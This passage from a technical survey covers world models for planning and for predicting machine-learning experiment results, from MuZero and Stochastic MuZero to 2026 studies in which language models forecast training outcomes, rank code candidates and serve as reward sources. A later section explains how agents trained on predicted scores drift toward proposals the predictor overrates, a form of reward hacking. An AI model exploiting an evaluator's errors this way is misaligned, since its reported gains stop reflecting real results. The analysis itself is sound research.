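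The games can also restart at any time under the same rules. An agent that loses a life in its first minute can try something else in the next, and what it learned about the ball's bounce remains true. Even two hours of play contains 100,000 actions, each followed by a real consequence. If a research agent needed 100,000 experiments at 45 GPU-hours each, they would take 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $64 million at the price Lin and colleagues use.

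### Adding chance to the model

MuZero's dynamics function gives one next state for each action, so it cannot correctly represent a game with dice. It can also make a search overestimate an action's value. Suppose a player tosses a coin, looks at it, and bets only when it shows heads. A winning bet scores 1, a losing bet scores -1, and not betting scores 0. Every bet in the stored games wins, so a model that receives only the actions learns that "toss, then bet" is worth 1. A search that starts before the toss may choose tossing over a guaranteed 0.7, although tossing is worth only 0.5.

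*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error and finds that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments. The policy prior again helps, by making the search less likely to follow the misleading action when the player seldom chose it.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stochastic MuZero, which handles randomness by splitting each step into two parts. One function predicts the *afterstate*, which is the state after the action but before any chance event. Another gives probabilities for a set of chance outcomes, and the dynamics function combines the afterstate with one of these outcomes to produce the next state. In the puzzle game 2048, the afterstate is the board after the player slides the tiles, and the chance outcome is the new tile that appears at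 random. The search tree alternates between the player's choices and chance outcomes.

The program matched or exceeded the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon, and it played Go as well as ordinary MuZero. Some of the earlier methods had a perfect simulator of the chance events, according to Hecate He (2022) in the trade publication Synced. Planning with a learned model can therefore work when results are random, provided that the training data shows how they vary. 2048 provides plenty of such data because a new tile appears at random after every move. A team that runs each training recipe only once has no comparable data on how its results vary with the random seed.

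### Video compression

MuZero's first full-scale commercial use was in compressing YouTube videos, according to Fortune (2022). A video encoder decides how much detail to keep in each frame. Because the file has a size limit, keeping more detail in one scene leaves less for the next, so the decisions form a sequence like the moves of a game. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these decisions and rewarded it for improving on its own earlier results. At equal quality, its files were 6.28% smaller on average than those from the encoder's standard method. The Decoder quotes a DeepMind figure of 4% for YouTube videos.

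MuZero's use in video compression shows that the method works outside games, but video compression has most of a game's advantages. A computer can encode the same video as often as needed and measure the size and quality each time. MuZero learned to predict the effects of its choices, but it still got exact results from the real encoder.

### When a learned model can replace a simulator

A learned model can do the look-ahead if there are enough informative real outcomes, new or stored, to train it. Frequent rewards help, and so does a detailed record of what followed each action, which was the largest single improvement in EfficientZero. If results vary by chance, the record also needs enough repeats to show how much they vary.

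The search also has to stay near actions that the training data covers, or someone has to check its recommendations in the real system. MuZero does both. Its prior steers the search toward familiar moves, and when the model overrates a move, MuZero tends to play it and is then trained on the real result. A model trained once on old records isn't corrected this way. The further a search moves from those records, the more likely it is to choose an action because the model overrates it.

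How accurate the model must be depends on the decision. Suppose a model of training experiments typically mispredicted the loss by 0.03. A team could safely use it to reject a learning-rate schedule that raised the loss by 0.5, but would still have to train the networks to choose reliably between two schedules whose losses differed by 0.01.

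## Predicting an experiment's result without finishing it

During search, MuZero uses a learned model in place of the game's rules. A research world model would similarly take the place of a machine-learning experiment. Given a description of a change to a training recipe, it would predict how much the change would improve the result. Several groups tested such predictions in 2026, mostly with general-purpose language models.

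### What goes in and what comes out

Wang and colleagues, whose 2,653 experiments supplied some of the costs given earlier, define the prediction by three inputs. The *environment*, *E*, is everything that stays fixed: the reference recipe, the network, the data, the compute budget and the test that scores the result. The *intervention*, *a*, is one concrete change to the code or settings. The *history*, *H*, is a list of past experiments, each with its environment, its intervention and the gain that somebody measured. A real experiment works like this:

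*s* ~ *E*(· | *a*), *g* = gain measured from *s*

Here *s* is what the run leaves behind, such as a trained network, and the sign ~ means that chance plays a part in it. The research world model, *M*, skips the run:

*ĝ* = *M*(*E*, *a*, *H*) ≈ median of *g* over the runs that might occur

Suppose a team could run the gradual learning-rate schedule with five seeds. Four runs gain 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and the fifth goes wrong and loses 0.50. The average gain is −0.084, but the median is 0.02, which better describes what one more run would probably show.

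In the experiments, *M* is Claude Opus 5. A program writes the environment, the intervention and the past records into one long prompt, and the model outputs a number. Its weights don't change, so it learns from the records only by reading them in the prompt.

MuZero's dynamics function returns a next state, which the search can feed back in with another action. A research world model returns only the predicted gain from a single experiment, so it resembles a value network more than a simulator. It does less than a value network, though, because it does not estimate where a line of work might lead. To look two experiments ahead, a program would have to add the first predicted gain to the records as if it were real and then predict again.

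Most other models of this kind also predict one step. Lin and colleagues predict the median gain of one proposed experiment, and Ko and colleagues predict what a program will print and whether it will crash. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a model that takes a finished solution and returns a simulated result.

### Earlier predictors

Researchers have tried to avoid finishing training runs for decades. As early as 1994, one group fitted power laws to the beginning of a learning curve to decide whether a network was worth training fully, according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022). A power law has the form

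loss after *t* updates = *a* + *b* × *t*^(−*c*)

If the loss is 3.7 after 1,000 updates, 3.1 after 4,000 and 2.8 after 16,000, the fitted curve has *a* = 2.5, *b* ≈ 38 and *c* = 0.5. Each fourfold increase in training halves the gap between the loss and 2.5, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.65 after 64,000 updates.

Researchers first applied this to neural networks' settings and soon afterwards to the search for better network designs, where evaluations also took a lot of computation (*Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search*, 2023). *Inductive Transfer for Neural Architecture Optimization* (2019) combined the partial curve with a description of the network and results from other datasets. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) introduced LC-PFN, a network that learned to extend curves by training on artificial ones.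 Its forecasts for a choice among 20 training runs took between three seconds and a minute, which was negligible compared with the time for the runs themselves.

A method that uses only the loss curve so far will miss the effect of later changes in the recipe. With the steep schedule, for example, much of the fall in loss comes after the late cut in the learning rate, so a power law fitted to the first part of the run would predict too high a final loss. A language model can read about the planned cut in the settings.

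### Predicting the effect of a single idea

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested what a model can predict without any past records. They gave each of eight Kaggle competitions a middling starting program. A language model proposed four changes to each program, then two further changes to each of the four results, for 12 ideas per competition. Three models did this, producing 288 ideas in total. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse while still looking reasonable, so that the outcomes would include both improvements and declines. Each idea ran once, for at most 15 minutes, and 269 produced usable data.

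Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. To compare tasks, the researchers divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Their main measure is *R*², the share of the variation that a straight line through the points accounts for. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1.

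Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, and two open-weight models 0.18 and 0.13. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Accuracy rose for every model when the researchers left out changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose sign may depend on how the data happened to be split.

*R*² varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, it was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. One of the dog-breed ideas made the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in part of the program. GPT-6 Astra had proposed it as a change that would do harm, and Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the change produced a gain of 1.00σ. On another task, predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, one idea added a column showing whether the giver's name was known, which nearly reveals the answer.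 Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, whereas the weakest model, Kimi K3, predicted a loss.

All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. This is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who can explain only half of the variation should make predictions that are closer to zero than the outcomes. A team that has a prediction and wants to estimate the outcome needs the slope of outcomes on predictions. This is *R*² divided by the slope of predictions on outcomes that Bansal and colleagues report, or 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the team should expect about 0.8σ, slightly less than predicted.

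An idea's result usually depended little on which model wrote the code. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their scores were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices to the model, or cases where one version failed. The models also did not favour their own proposals.

### What the top-ranked idea is worth

Bansal and colleagues convert *R*² into an expected gain. If predictions and outcomes are normally distributed, the idea that a model ranks first achieves, on average, √*R*² times the gain of the best idea, with both gains measured relative to the average idea.

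The reasoning takes a few steps. Let *ρ* be the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so that *ρ*² = *R*², and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Each outcome then has two parts:

outcome = *ρ* × prediction + remainder

The remainder is independent of the prediction. Among *n* ideas, let *m* be the average size of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve. The idea with the highest prediction has a prediction of about *m*. Its remainder is zero on average, because the idea was chosen only for its prediction, so its expected outcome is *ρ* × *m*. The best idea has an expected outcome of *m*, so the ratio of the first expected outcome to the second is *ρ*, or √*R*². *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) generalizes this result to an item at any rank.

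With *R*² = 0.49, the ratio is 0.7. The best of 60 ideas lies 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the one that Opus 5.5 ranks first should lie about 1.6 above it. The team in the earlier example did equally well by running all 60 changes once, with noise as large as the spread of true gains, and keeping the top scorer, so in this idealised case the predictions select as well as 60 noisy experiments.

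Real searches will usually do worse than 70%, for two reasons. The first is that the 70% measures gain over the average idea, while a team needs to improve on its current recipe. Suppose the average of 16 ideas scores 1 standard deviation below the current recipe. The best idea is 1.77 standard deviations above that average, so it improves on the recipe by 0.77. The top-ranked idea is 1.24 above the average, so it improves on the recipe by 0.24, which is 31% of the best idea's gain.

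The other reason is that half of the ideas in the test were meant to do harm, and a wide spread between good and bad ideas raises *R*². A team normally chooses among proposals that all looked promising to somebody. If the predictable part of the variation were half as large among such proposals and the unpredictable part stayed the same, *R*² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32 and the ratio to 57%. However, each idea ran only once, so some of the variation that Opus 5.5 failed to explain must be noise that no model could have predicted.

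### Ranking candidates in pairs

Other researchers ask only which of two candidates will do better. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, chose this form because they found language models unreliable when forecasting the score itself. (Jaffe and Sherburn do test score forecasts, as part of TasteVal.) With bell curves, a correlation of *ρ* puts a pair in the right order with probability

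1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*) / π

For *ρ* = 0.7 that is 75%, which gives a rough common scale.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs. Given a checked report on the data, language models chose the better program 61.5% of the time. Foster and colleagues tested three leading models on 1,000 pairs from earlier agent runs. Separately, the models scored between 65% and 67%, and another model that read all three arguments before deciding scored 69%. Foster and colleagues had removed near-ties, which makes the task easier, so the gap between their results and Opus 5.5's 75% may be wider than it appears.

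When an agent could first spend five minutes running cut-down versions of the two programs on one chip, accuracy rose to 79%, a bigger gain than from combining the models. Half an hour raised it to 83% and four hours to 84%. These runs misled the agent mainly when it had removed something the program depended on, such as its learning-rate schedule.

### What past experiments add

Bansal and colleagues gave their models no earlier results, but Wang and colleagues measured how much such results help. In each of five environments, they showed Claude Opus 5 part of the records and asked it to predict the gains from changes those records did not cover. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them.

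They also measured regret. The model picks 3 candidates from a pool of 16, and regret is the gain of the best candidate in the pool minus the gain of the best one picked. The table gives averages over many random pools.

| Environment | Rank correlation without and with records | Regret, random picks | Regret, no records | Regret, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, OLMo3 (bits per byte) | 0.62, 0.90 | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
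| Pre-training, diffusion model (bits per byte) | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| Teaching mathematics (points) | 0.43, 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming (points) | 0.48, 0.62 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Serving software (tokens per second) | 0.54, 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

The records reduced regret by 58% on average. But in the OLMo3 row, most of the improvement over random picks comes from the language model's prior knowledge, which lowers regret by 0.0104. The records lower it by a further 0.0021. That benefit is too small to notice in a single choice of recipe, because repeated runs of the reference recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0054. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a team would need more than 100 runs of each recipe to confirm a difference of 0.0021, and about 5 to confirm one of 0.0104.

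The programming row is more encouraging. Regret falls by well over a point, even though the model had only 34 past runs to read. This is also the environment where each run costs the most.

A method that ranks options well overall may still choose poorly at the top. For serving software, a simple statistical method that copies the results of similar past changes had a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.88 for the language model with records, but the simple method had lower regret, at 1.62 tokens per second.

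#### Records from other environments

Past results would be more useful if they carried over to new models. In a second test, the language model read 244 records from four small pre-training environments and predicted results in a fifth, for changes that had no near-duplicates in the records. Mean rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and average regret fell by 52%. The improvement in ranking was clear in three of the five environments and could have been chance in the other two. In Marin, one of those two, regret rose slightly.

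The statistical method, a nearest-neighbour predictor, failed here. It finds the most similar changes in the records and predicts their median gain. One candidate was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). Most such changes had helped in the other environments, so the method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat, the target environment, already used Muon in its reference recipe, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. The language model, which had no records, predicted that the variant would worsen the result by 0.035, presumably because it could read in the recipe that Nanochat already used Muon. Over all the Nanochat candidates, the nearest-neighbour predictor's regret was nearly twice that of random picks.

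#### Several rounds of choices

Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer search on OLMo3. In each of eight rounds, the model received 16 new candidates, chose 3 from all those available, and was given their measured results before the next round. The best gain after 24 choices was 15.8% higher when the model started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started without them, and 11.6% higher when the 244 records came from other environments.

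These percentages leave out the compute needed to produce the records. At about 18 GPU-hours each, the 24 chosen experiments would take about 430 GPU-hours, while the 244 OLMo3 records took around 4,400. A 15.8% improvement in one search would not justify that much compute, but the approach makes sense if the records already exist or will guide many searches. Rating 16 candidates by prediction costs about $6, while a typical experiment in the collection costs $127.

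Records also improved predictions more than using a better model or more reasoning did. Across 13 language models, the worst one with records (0.64) ranked the OLMo3 candidates better than the best one without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. In the Kaggle test, where the models had no records to read, more reasoning raised Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49.

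### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

A team can also start an experiment and predict the rest. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs from public sources. For each run, a forecaster received the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description and parts of the code, then predicted the curve at eight later points.

They score a forecast by its *skill*:

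skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than assuming that nothing further will change has a skill of 0. In one run the loss was 6.79 after a fifth of the training and 5.14 at the end. Claude Opus 5's forecasts were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 1.24 for repeating 6.79, so their skill was 0.96. Even so, the forecast of the final loss was 0.16 too low, eight times the 0.02 difference between the gradual schedule and the old recipe.

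| Runs | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, loss | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs by members of the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, LC-PFN does nearly as well as the best language model, even without a description of the experiment. Reward curves are much noisier, and on these the description raised Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Runs by members of the public were hard to forecast mainly because their owners recorded few measurements. Thinning out good logs to the same density and adding similar noise reproduced almost all of the drop in skill.

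Failing runs gave little warning. The researchers mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before the failure, with 2% of the training budget to go, the best language models rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. Ten percent ahead, that fell to between 61% and 67%. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures. (A check on the statistic that had defined 38 of the failures did better.)

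As in the work on OLMo3, the model's predictions improved with past experience but not with extra effort. Putting the complete curves of three related runs into the prompt reduced its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Letting the model work as an agent, with files, Python and literature search, cost 2 to 18 times as much and never changed its skill by more than 0.11.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 2 billion weights, on 918 public runs. It matched Opus 5 on loss curves, and on 129 runs from after its training it scored 0.72 against Opus 5's 0.74. Fewer than a thousand outcomes were enough to train this learned judge, and other people had paid for the runs. The method did not work for reinforcement learning, where none of the trained models beat simply predicting that the last value would repeat, and more training data made them worse.

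### Stopping the losers early

The point of such a forecast is to stop runs that won't win. If a team starts *n* runs of equal cost, watches all of them for 20% of the training and finishes only *m*, it spends this share of the full budget:

0.2 + 0.8 × *m*/*n*

With ten runs, finishing one costs 28% of the full budget and finishing three costs 44%.

Zhao and colleagues replayed this decision on ten old sets of pre-training runs from two projects, Marin and DCLM. Each set varied settings such as the learning rate. They kept only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast would finish best. The difference between its final loss and the best run's was within 1% of the gap between the set's best and worst runs. Keeping the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark matched this result only when a team finished a quarter of the Marin runs or half of the DCLM runs. Compared with keeping the leaders, the forecasts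 therefore reduced the training budget by 33.5% on Marin and 42.6% on DCLM.

Watching the leaders is already a strong method. It used 44% of the full budget on Marin, and the forecasts reduced that to 29%. The researchers calculated this further saving afterwards, using six sets of finished runs from one project and four from the other. The forecasts gave no improvement on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept a quarter of the runs in every set and compared all the main language models with the simple rule, the models did better 26 times, worse 141 times and equally well 366 times.

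A more accurate forecaster can also make worse decisions. On the Marin runs, Opus 5 had higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 against 0.75), but the single run it kept fell short of the best by an average of 19% of the range. A forecaster that predicts 0.1 too high for every run in a set has lower skill but still keeps the same run. If it instead predicts every run correctly except the best two, which it swaps, it stops the best run even though its skill hardly changes.

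The researchers also trained 72 small models of their own to test whether a forecaster could predict an effect that the early curve did not show. In half of the runs, a code change froze part of the network after 30% of the training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were told about the change, and both picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in this way. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark would have been right 46% of the time. Freezing did harm in every pair, so one correct judgement was enough to get all 36 right. In 33 pairs that differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Opus 5 was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%.

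### Larger models and unfamiliar ideas

Most of these tests use small networks. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between recipes in pre-training environments whose networks have 100 to 190 million weights, and the Kaggle programs had to finish within 15 minutes. No test in this group has a model predict a very large run's results from those of small runs, the prediction that would save a laboratory the most.

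Prediction may help less on heavily tuned recipes. On Qwen3, letting a language model choose without any records removed 94% of the regret of random picks. On Nanochat, which began as a heavily tuned public recipe, it removed 40%. Adding records from other environments raised that to 73%, but Nanochat's regret was still the second-highest of the five, almost the same as OLMo3's. One environment is weak evidence, but the result fits the Muon example, where a change that helps an ordinary recipe hurts one that already includes it. Leading laboratories work on recipes that already include such changes.

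The tests also involve familiar changes to learning rates, optimisers, network layers and input features, and a language model's training data contains many accounts of their effects. The closest thing to a test on new ideas is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing methods from published papers and gave it a tool for finding related work. On 1,585 later pairs, it picked the better method 77% of the time, whereas without the training it did little better than chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, it got 64% right, compared with 49% for the majority vote of five specialists.

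Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 33 pairs built on unpublished ideas, about half from researchers and half from a language model. It was right on 21, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, so none involved training a network differently. A larger test would take a lot of expert time, since each idea took an expert 103 hours on average to carry out.

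The models also cannot yet predict where a line of research will end up, which is closer to what a value network does for a game. Zhao and colleagues gave forecasters the first part of a research agent's progress, measured as its best score so far, and asked them to predict the rest. On a single agent's run, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay the same. When the models could read several agents' runs on each task, they could rank the tasks by how much scores would still improve, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

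## Searching and training against predicted results

The tests described so far compared a predictor's forecasts with the results of a fixed list of experiments. In practice, the forecasts also influence which experiments are considered. A search picks the candidates with the highest predictions, and a program trained on predictions learns to propose more candidates like them. Both favour experiments that the predictor overrates.

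### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a team has 100 proposed changes to a training recipe, and 95 of them are of familiar kinds. The true gains from these 95 run from −0.005 to 0.025, with an average of 0.01, and the predictor gets each gain exactly right. The other five change the batch size (the number of examples in each update) in a way that no past experiment covers. The predicted gain for each is 0.03, but each actually loses 0.02.

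This predictor is excellent by the usual measures, with an average error of 0.0025 and 90% of pairs in the right order. But a search that runs only the top-rated change will pick one of the five and lose 0.02, when it could have gained 0.025. The team has to run a batch-size change to discover the mistake, because repeating the prediction will only repeat it.

Training a proposer on these predictions makes the problem worse. If a share *q* of its proposals are batch-size changes, then

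average predicted gain = 0.01 + 0.02*q*

average real gain = 0.01 − 0.03*q*

Training raises the predicted gain, most easily by raising *q*. At *q* = 0.05, the predicted gain averages 0.011 and the real gain 0.0085, so the two are close. At *q* = 0.8, the predicted gain has risen to 0.026 and the real gain has fallen to −0.014. The predictor has not changed, but it now puts only 11% of untied pairs in the right order. Most untied pairs now compare a batch-size change with a familiar change, and it gets all of those wrong.

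Lin and colleagues express the general case as

average real gain = average predicted gain + average of (real gain − predicted gain)

with all three averages taken over the current proposer's output. Training on predictions raises the middle term and has no information about the last one.

### Choosing programs before running them

Zheng and colleagues found that language models picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% of the time, and they used such predictions in a search agent called ForeAgent. Before any candidate programs run, a language model predicts which will do better, with a confidence level for each prediction. The agent uses the confident predictions to discard candidates, then runs the rest. Compared with an agent that runs every candidate, ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many, reached its results six times as fast and scored 6% higher.

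Choosing from longer lists was harder. The language model put the best program first only 31% of the time, and its rank correlation with the real order was about 0.23. The 31% is not directly comparable with the accuracy on pairs, because guessing also does worse on longer lists, but a correlation of 0.23 is weak for a list of any length. The real run at the end limits the harm from bad predictions, because an overrated program wastes one run before it gets a real score.

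Ko and colleagues built MLE-World, a predictor that takes a program's code, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It outputs the text that the program would print, including error messages, the training log and the validation score. A search agent can therefore use a predicted error message to repair a bug without waiting for the program to crash.

Ko and colleagues made MLE-World by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion weights on 497,056 programs. Agents using AIDE, the tree search over scripts, had already run these programs on 17 Kaggle tasks, and more than half of the programs had crashed. The team tested MLE-World on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. If a program crashed, the predicted output counted as correct if it would lead a programmer to the same repair as the real output. If a program ran successfully, the predicted final score had to be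 within 15% of the real one.

MLE-World's output agreed with the real output for 77.9% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 28% for copying the output of the most similar training program. Its lead over a simple baseline was smaller for predicting the score alone. MLE-World came within 5% of the real validation score 78% of the time, while the median score of past programs on the same task did so 55% of the time. Programs that ran out of time were the hardest to predict, with 46% agreement.

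### Five ways to search with predicted output

At each step of the search, a coding model writes four candidates and MLE-World predicts their outputs. Ko and colleagues compared five rules for turning these into one program:

- Best-of-N takes the candidate with the best predicted score.
- Sequential writes the candidates one after another, revising each in light of the previous one's predicted output, and then takes the best predicted score.
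- Pairwise has a language model compare the candidates two at a time, with their predicted outputs, until one remains.
- Fusion has the coding model write a new program that combines ideas from all four.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score.

The uncertainty comes from the first token of each prediction, which names the way the program ends: normally, or with one of 81 kinds of error. If MLE-World gives its most likely ending a probability of 0.8, its confidence is 0.8 and the uncertainty *u* is 0.2. For a score where higher is better, UCB picks the candidate with the largest

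(predicted score − best real score) / best real score + 0.5 × *u*

Suppose the best real score so far is 0.80, and UCB ranks each candidate by its predicted relative improvement over that score plus half its uncertainty. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.84 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.82 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125, so UCB picks the second candidate.

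A bonus for uncertainty makes sense even though candidates may be overrated, because the chosen program then gets a real run. An overrated program wastes one run, but the search permanently misses a good program if a low prediction keeps it from ever being run.

### When to run a program for real

Ko and colleagues also tested a *confidence gate*, which skips some real runs and continues the search from the predicted output. If MLE-World predicts that the chosen program will succeed, the gate runs it only when confidence is below 0.50. The threshold is higher for predicted crashes, 0.56 or 0.83 depending on the search rule. A program that crashes typically does so within about 3 seconds, so checking for a crash takes little time, while a typical successful run takes about two minutes. The gate never runs a program that is predicted to time out.

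The gate also runs every candidate whose predicted score would be a new best, however high the confidence. This protects the search from overrated programs and ensures that the final submission has a real validation score.

The table gives the percentage of human competitors that the agent beat, averaged over 17 tasks with three repeats each, and the hours of real execution within a 12-hour limit.

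| Search rule | Result without gate | Result with gate | Hours without gate | Hours with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Sequential | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Pairwise | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Fusion | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| UCB | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

The headline gain of up to 22.1% is the rise from 45.4 to 55.4 in the best of ten settings, so it probably includes some luck. AIDE's average also has a standard error of 4.8 points. All ten settings beat AIDE, but if AIDE's average was low by chance, all ten gains would be overstated. The gate cuts execution time by 30% to 40%, which is much larger than the margin of error.

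In a separate eight-hour test of Best-of-N, Ko and colleagues replaced the confidence gate with one that ran half of the optional checks at random. The results were about equally good (47.4, against 47.2 with the confidence gate), but real execution took 5.5 hours instead of 4.5. Without any gate it took 6.1 hours, so random skipping accounts for only about a third of the time the confidence gate saved, and the rest comes from using confidence to choose which checks to skip.

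### Where the improvement comes from

To find out which part of the prediction helps, Ko and colleagues took 153 situations from recorded searches, generated four candidates for each and ran them all. A random pick beat 10.9% of human competitors on average. A random pick among the candidates that MLE-World predicted would work beat 16.4%, and picking the one with the best predicted score raised this only to 17.1%. Choosing by real validation scores reached 19.8%.

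Most of the benefit thus comes from avoiding broken programs. In the eight-hour searches, 84% of the programs that AIDE ran by itself crashed. The coding model had only 9 billion weights. A stronger one would probably write fewer broken programs, so MLE-World would help less.

Collecting this much training data from larger experiments would also be hard. If each run took 45 GPU-hours, 497,056 runs would take more than 22 million GPU-hours and cost over $300 million at the price Lin and colleagues use. Ko and colleagues could collect that many runs because most of the programs crashed early or trained small models.

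Much of what MLE-World learned also seems specific to its 17 tasks. On three other tasks, its agreement with the real output fell to 53.3%, while DeepSeek's stayed about the same, at 42.1%. MLE-World still did better than DeepSeek, perhaps because programs for different tasks share many operations, such as loading images, and fail in similar ways.

### Training agents on predicted scores

A search uses a prediction to make one choice, but reinforcement learning uses predictions as rewards, so prediction errors also change what the agent proposes later.

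*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) reduces the risk by predicting results only for operations that are slow to run. A small network, called a router, estimates whether an operation is quick. The system runs quick operations, such as inspecting a table, and uses a language model with 8 billion weights to predict the results of slow ones, such as training a model. The language model was trained on about 8,000 executed operations.

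Training an agent on predicted results was about 14 times as fast as running every experiment. The agent's leaderboard score rose from 13.8 to 17.7, compared with 18.1 after training on real results. When Yang and colleagues instead used DeepSeek 3.2 as the simulator, without training it for the task, its predictions were poor and the agent's score fell from 13.8 to 10.9.

However, Yang and colleagues found that DSWorld was right 95% of the time about whether code would run, but picked the better of two solutions only 51.8% of the time, hardly better than chance. The agent may therefore have learned mainly to write code that runs. It also trained for only 10 steps, so its proposals had little time to move away from the predictor's training data.

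#### Correcting the scores

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* introduces a method called WMRL, which runs a small share of the agent's programs for real throughout training. It treats each prediction as

predicted score = real score + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many programs, but bias does not. The paper proves an upper limit on how far the trained agent can fall below the best possible score. When all the rewards are predictions, this limit includes a term proportional to the square of the largest bias, and longer training does not remove that term.

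WMRL therefore gets both predicted and real scores for about 10% of the groups of attempts. It fits a rising curve from predicted to real scores and uses that curve to correct the other predictions. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.6, the agent receives 0.6. WMRL also gives the real scores more weight when the corrected predictions have been less accurate.

The researchers trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. Each agent's predictor was an unchanged copy of the same model. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile on Kaggle tasks that the agents had not trained on.

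| Source of the rewards | 4-billion agent | 9-billion agent | GPU-hours, 9-billion agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | – |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions with 10% real runs, corrected | 16.4 | 21.6 | 349 |

Adding the real scores without the two corrections gave only 13.5 and 16.8, so the benefit depends on how the method uses the real scores. It is less clear why corrected predictions should beat real runs. The reported scores average eight attempts per task, but averaging does not show how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

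The rising curve can shrink the difference between two predictions, but it can't reverse their order. In the earlier example, the batch-size changes have the highest predictions, so after the correction they would still rank at least as high as the best familiar change. The proof that the bias disappears assumes that better programs get higher predictions apart from noise, and in the example they don't. Only the real scores would then push the agent in the right direction.

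### LM2LM: correcting the records

LM2LM, the method that Lin and colleagues developed, gives the predictor new evidence about the kinds of proposal it currently overrates. It applies to training recipes for language models, where a real run takes hours. It has five steps:

1. Run 100 varied changes to the recipes of small language models and record their gains.
2. Put these records in the prompt of GPT-6-sol, which then predicts the gain of any new proposal.
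3. Train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes. It writes eight proposals for each research state, and training makes those with above-average predictions more likely.
4. After 16, 40 and 64 updates, run some of the highest-rated proposals for real (31, 38 and 31 of them) and add the results to the records.
5. Stop after 96 updates.

LM2LM bases the reward on the predicted gain, which it divides by the typical spread on that task and caps at 6 in either direction so that a few extreme predictions can't dominate. It also penalises repeated proposals and adds a small bonus for unusual ones, which discourages the loss of variety that Si and colleagues saw when they trained a proposer on real results.

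GPT-6-sol scored about 24,600 proposals over the 96 updates, close to the 25,600 estimated for training on real runs alone. LM2LM needed 200 real runs, including the 100 starting records.

#### What happens without new records

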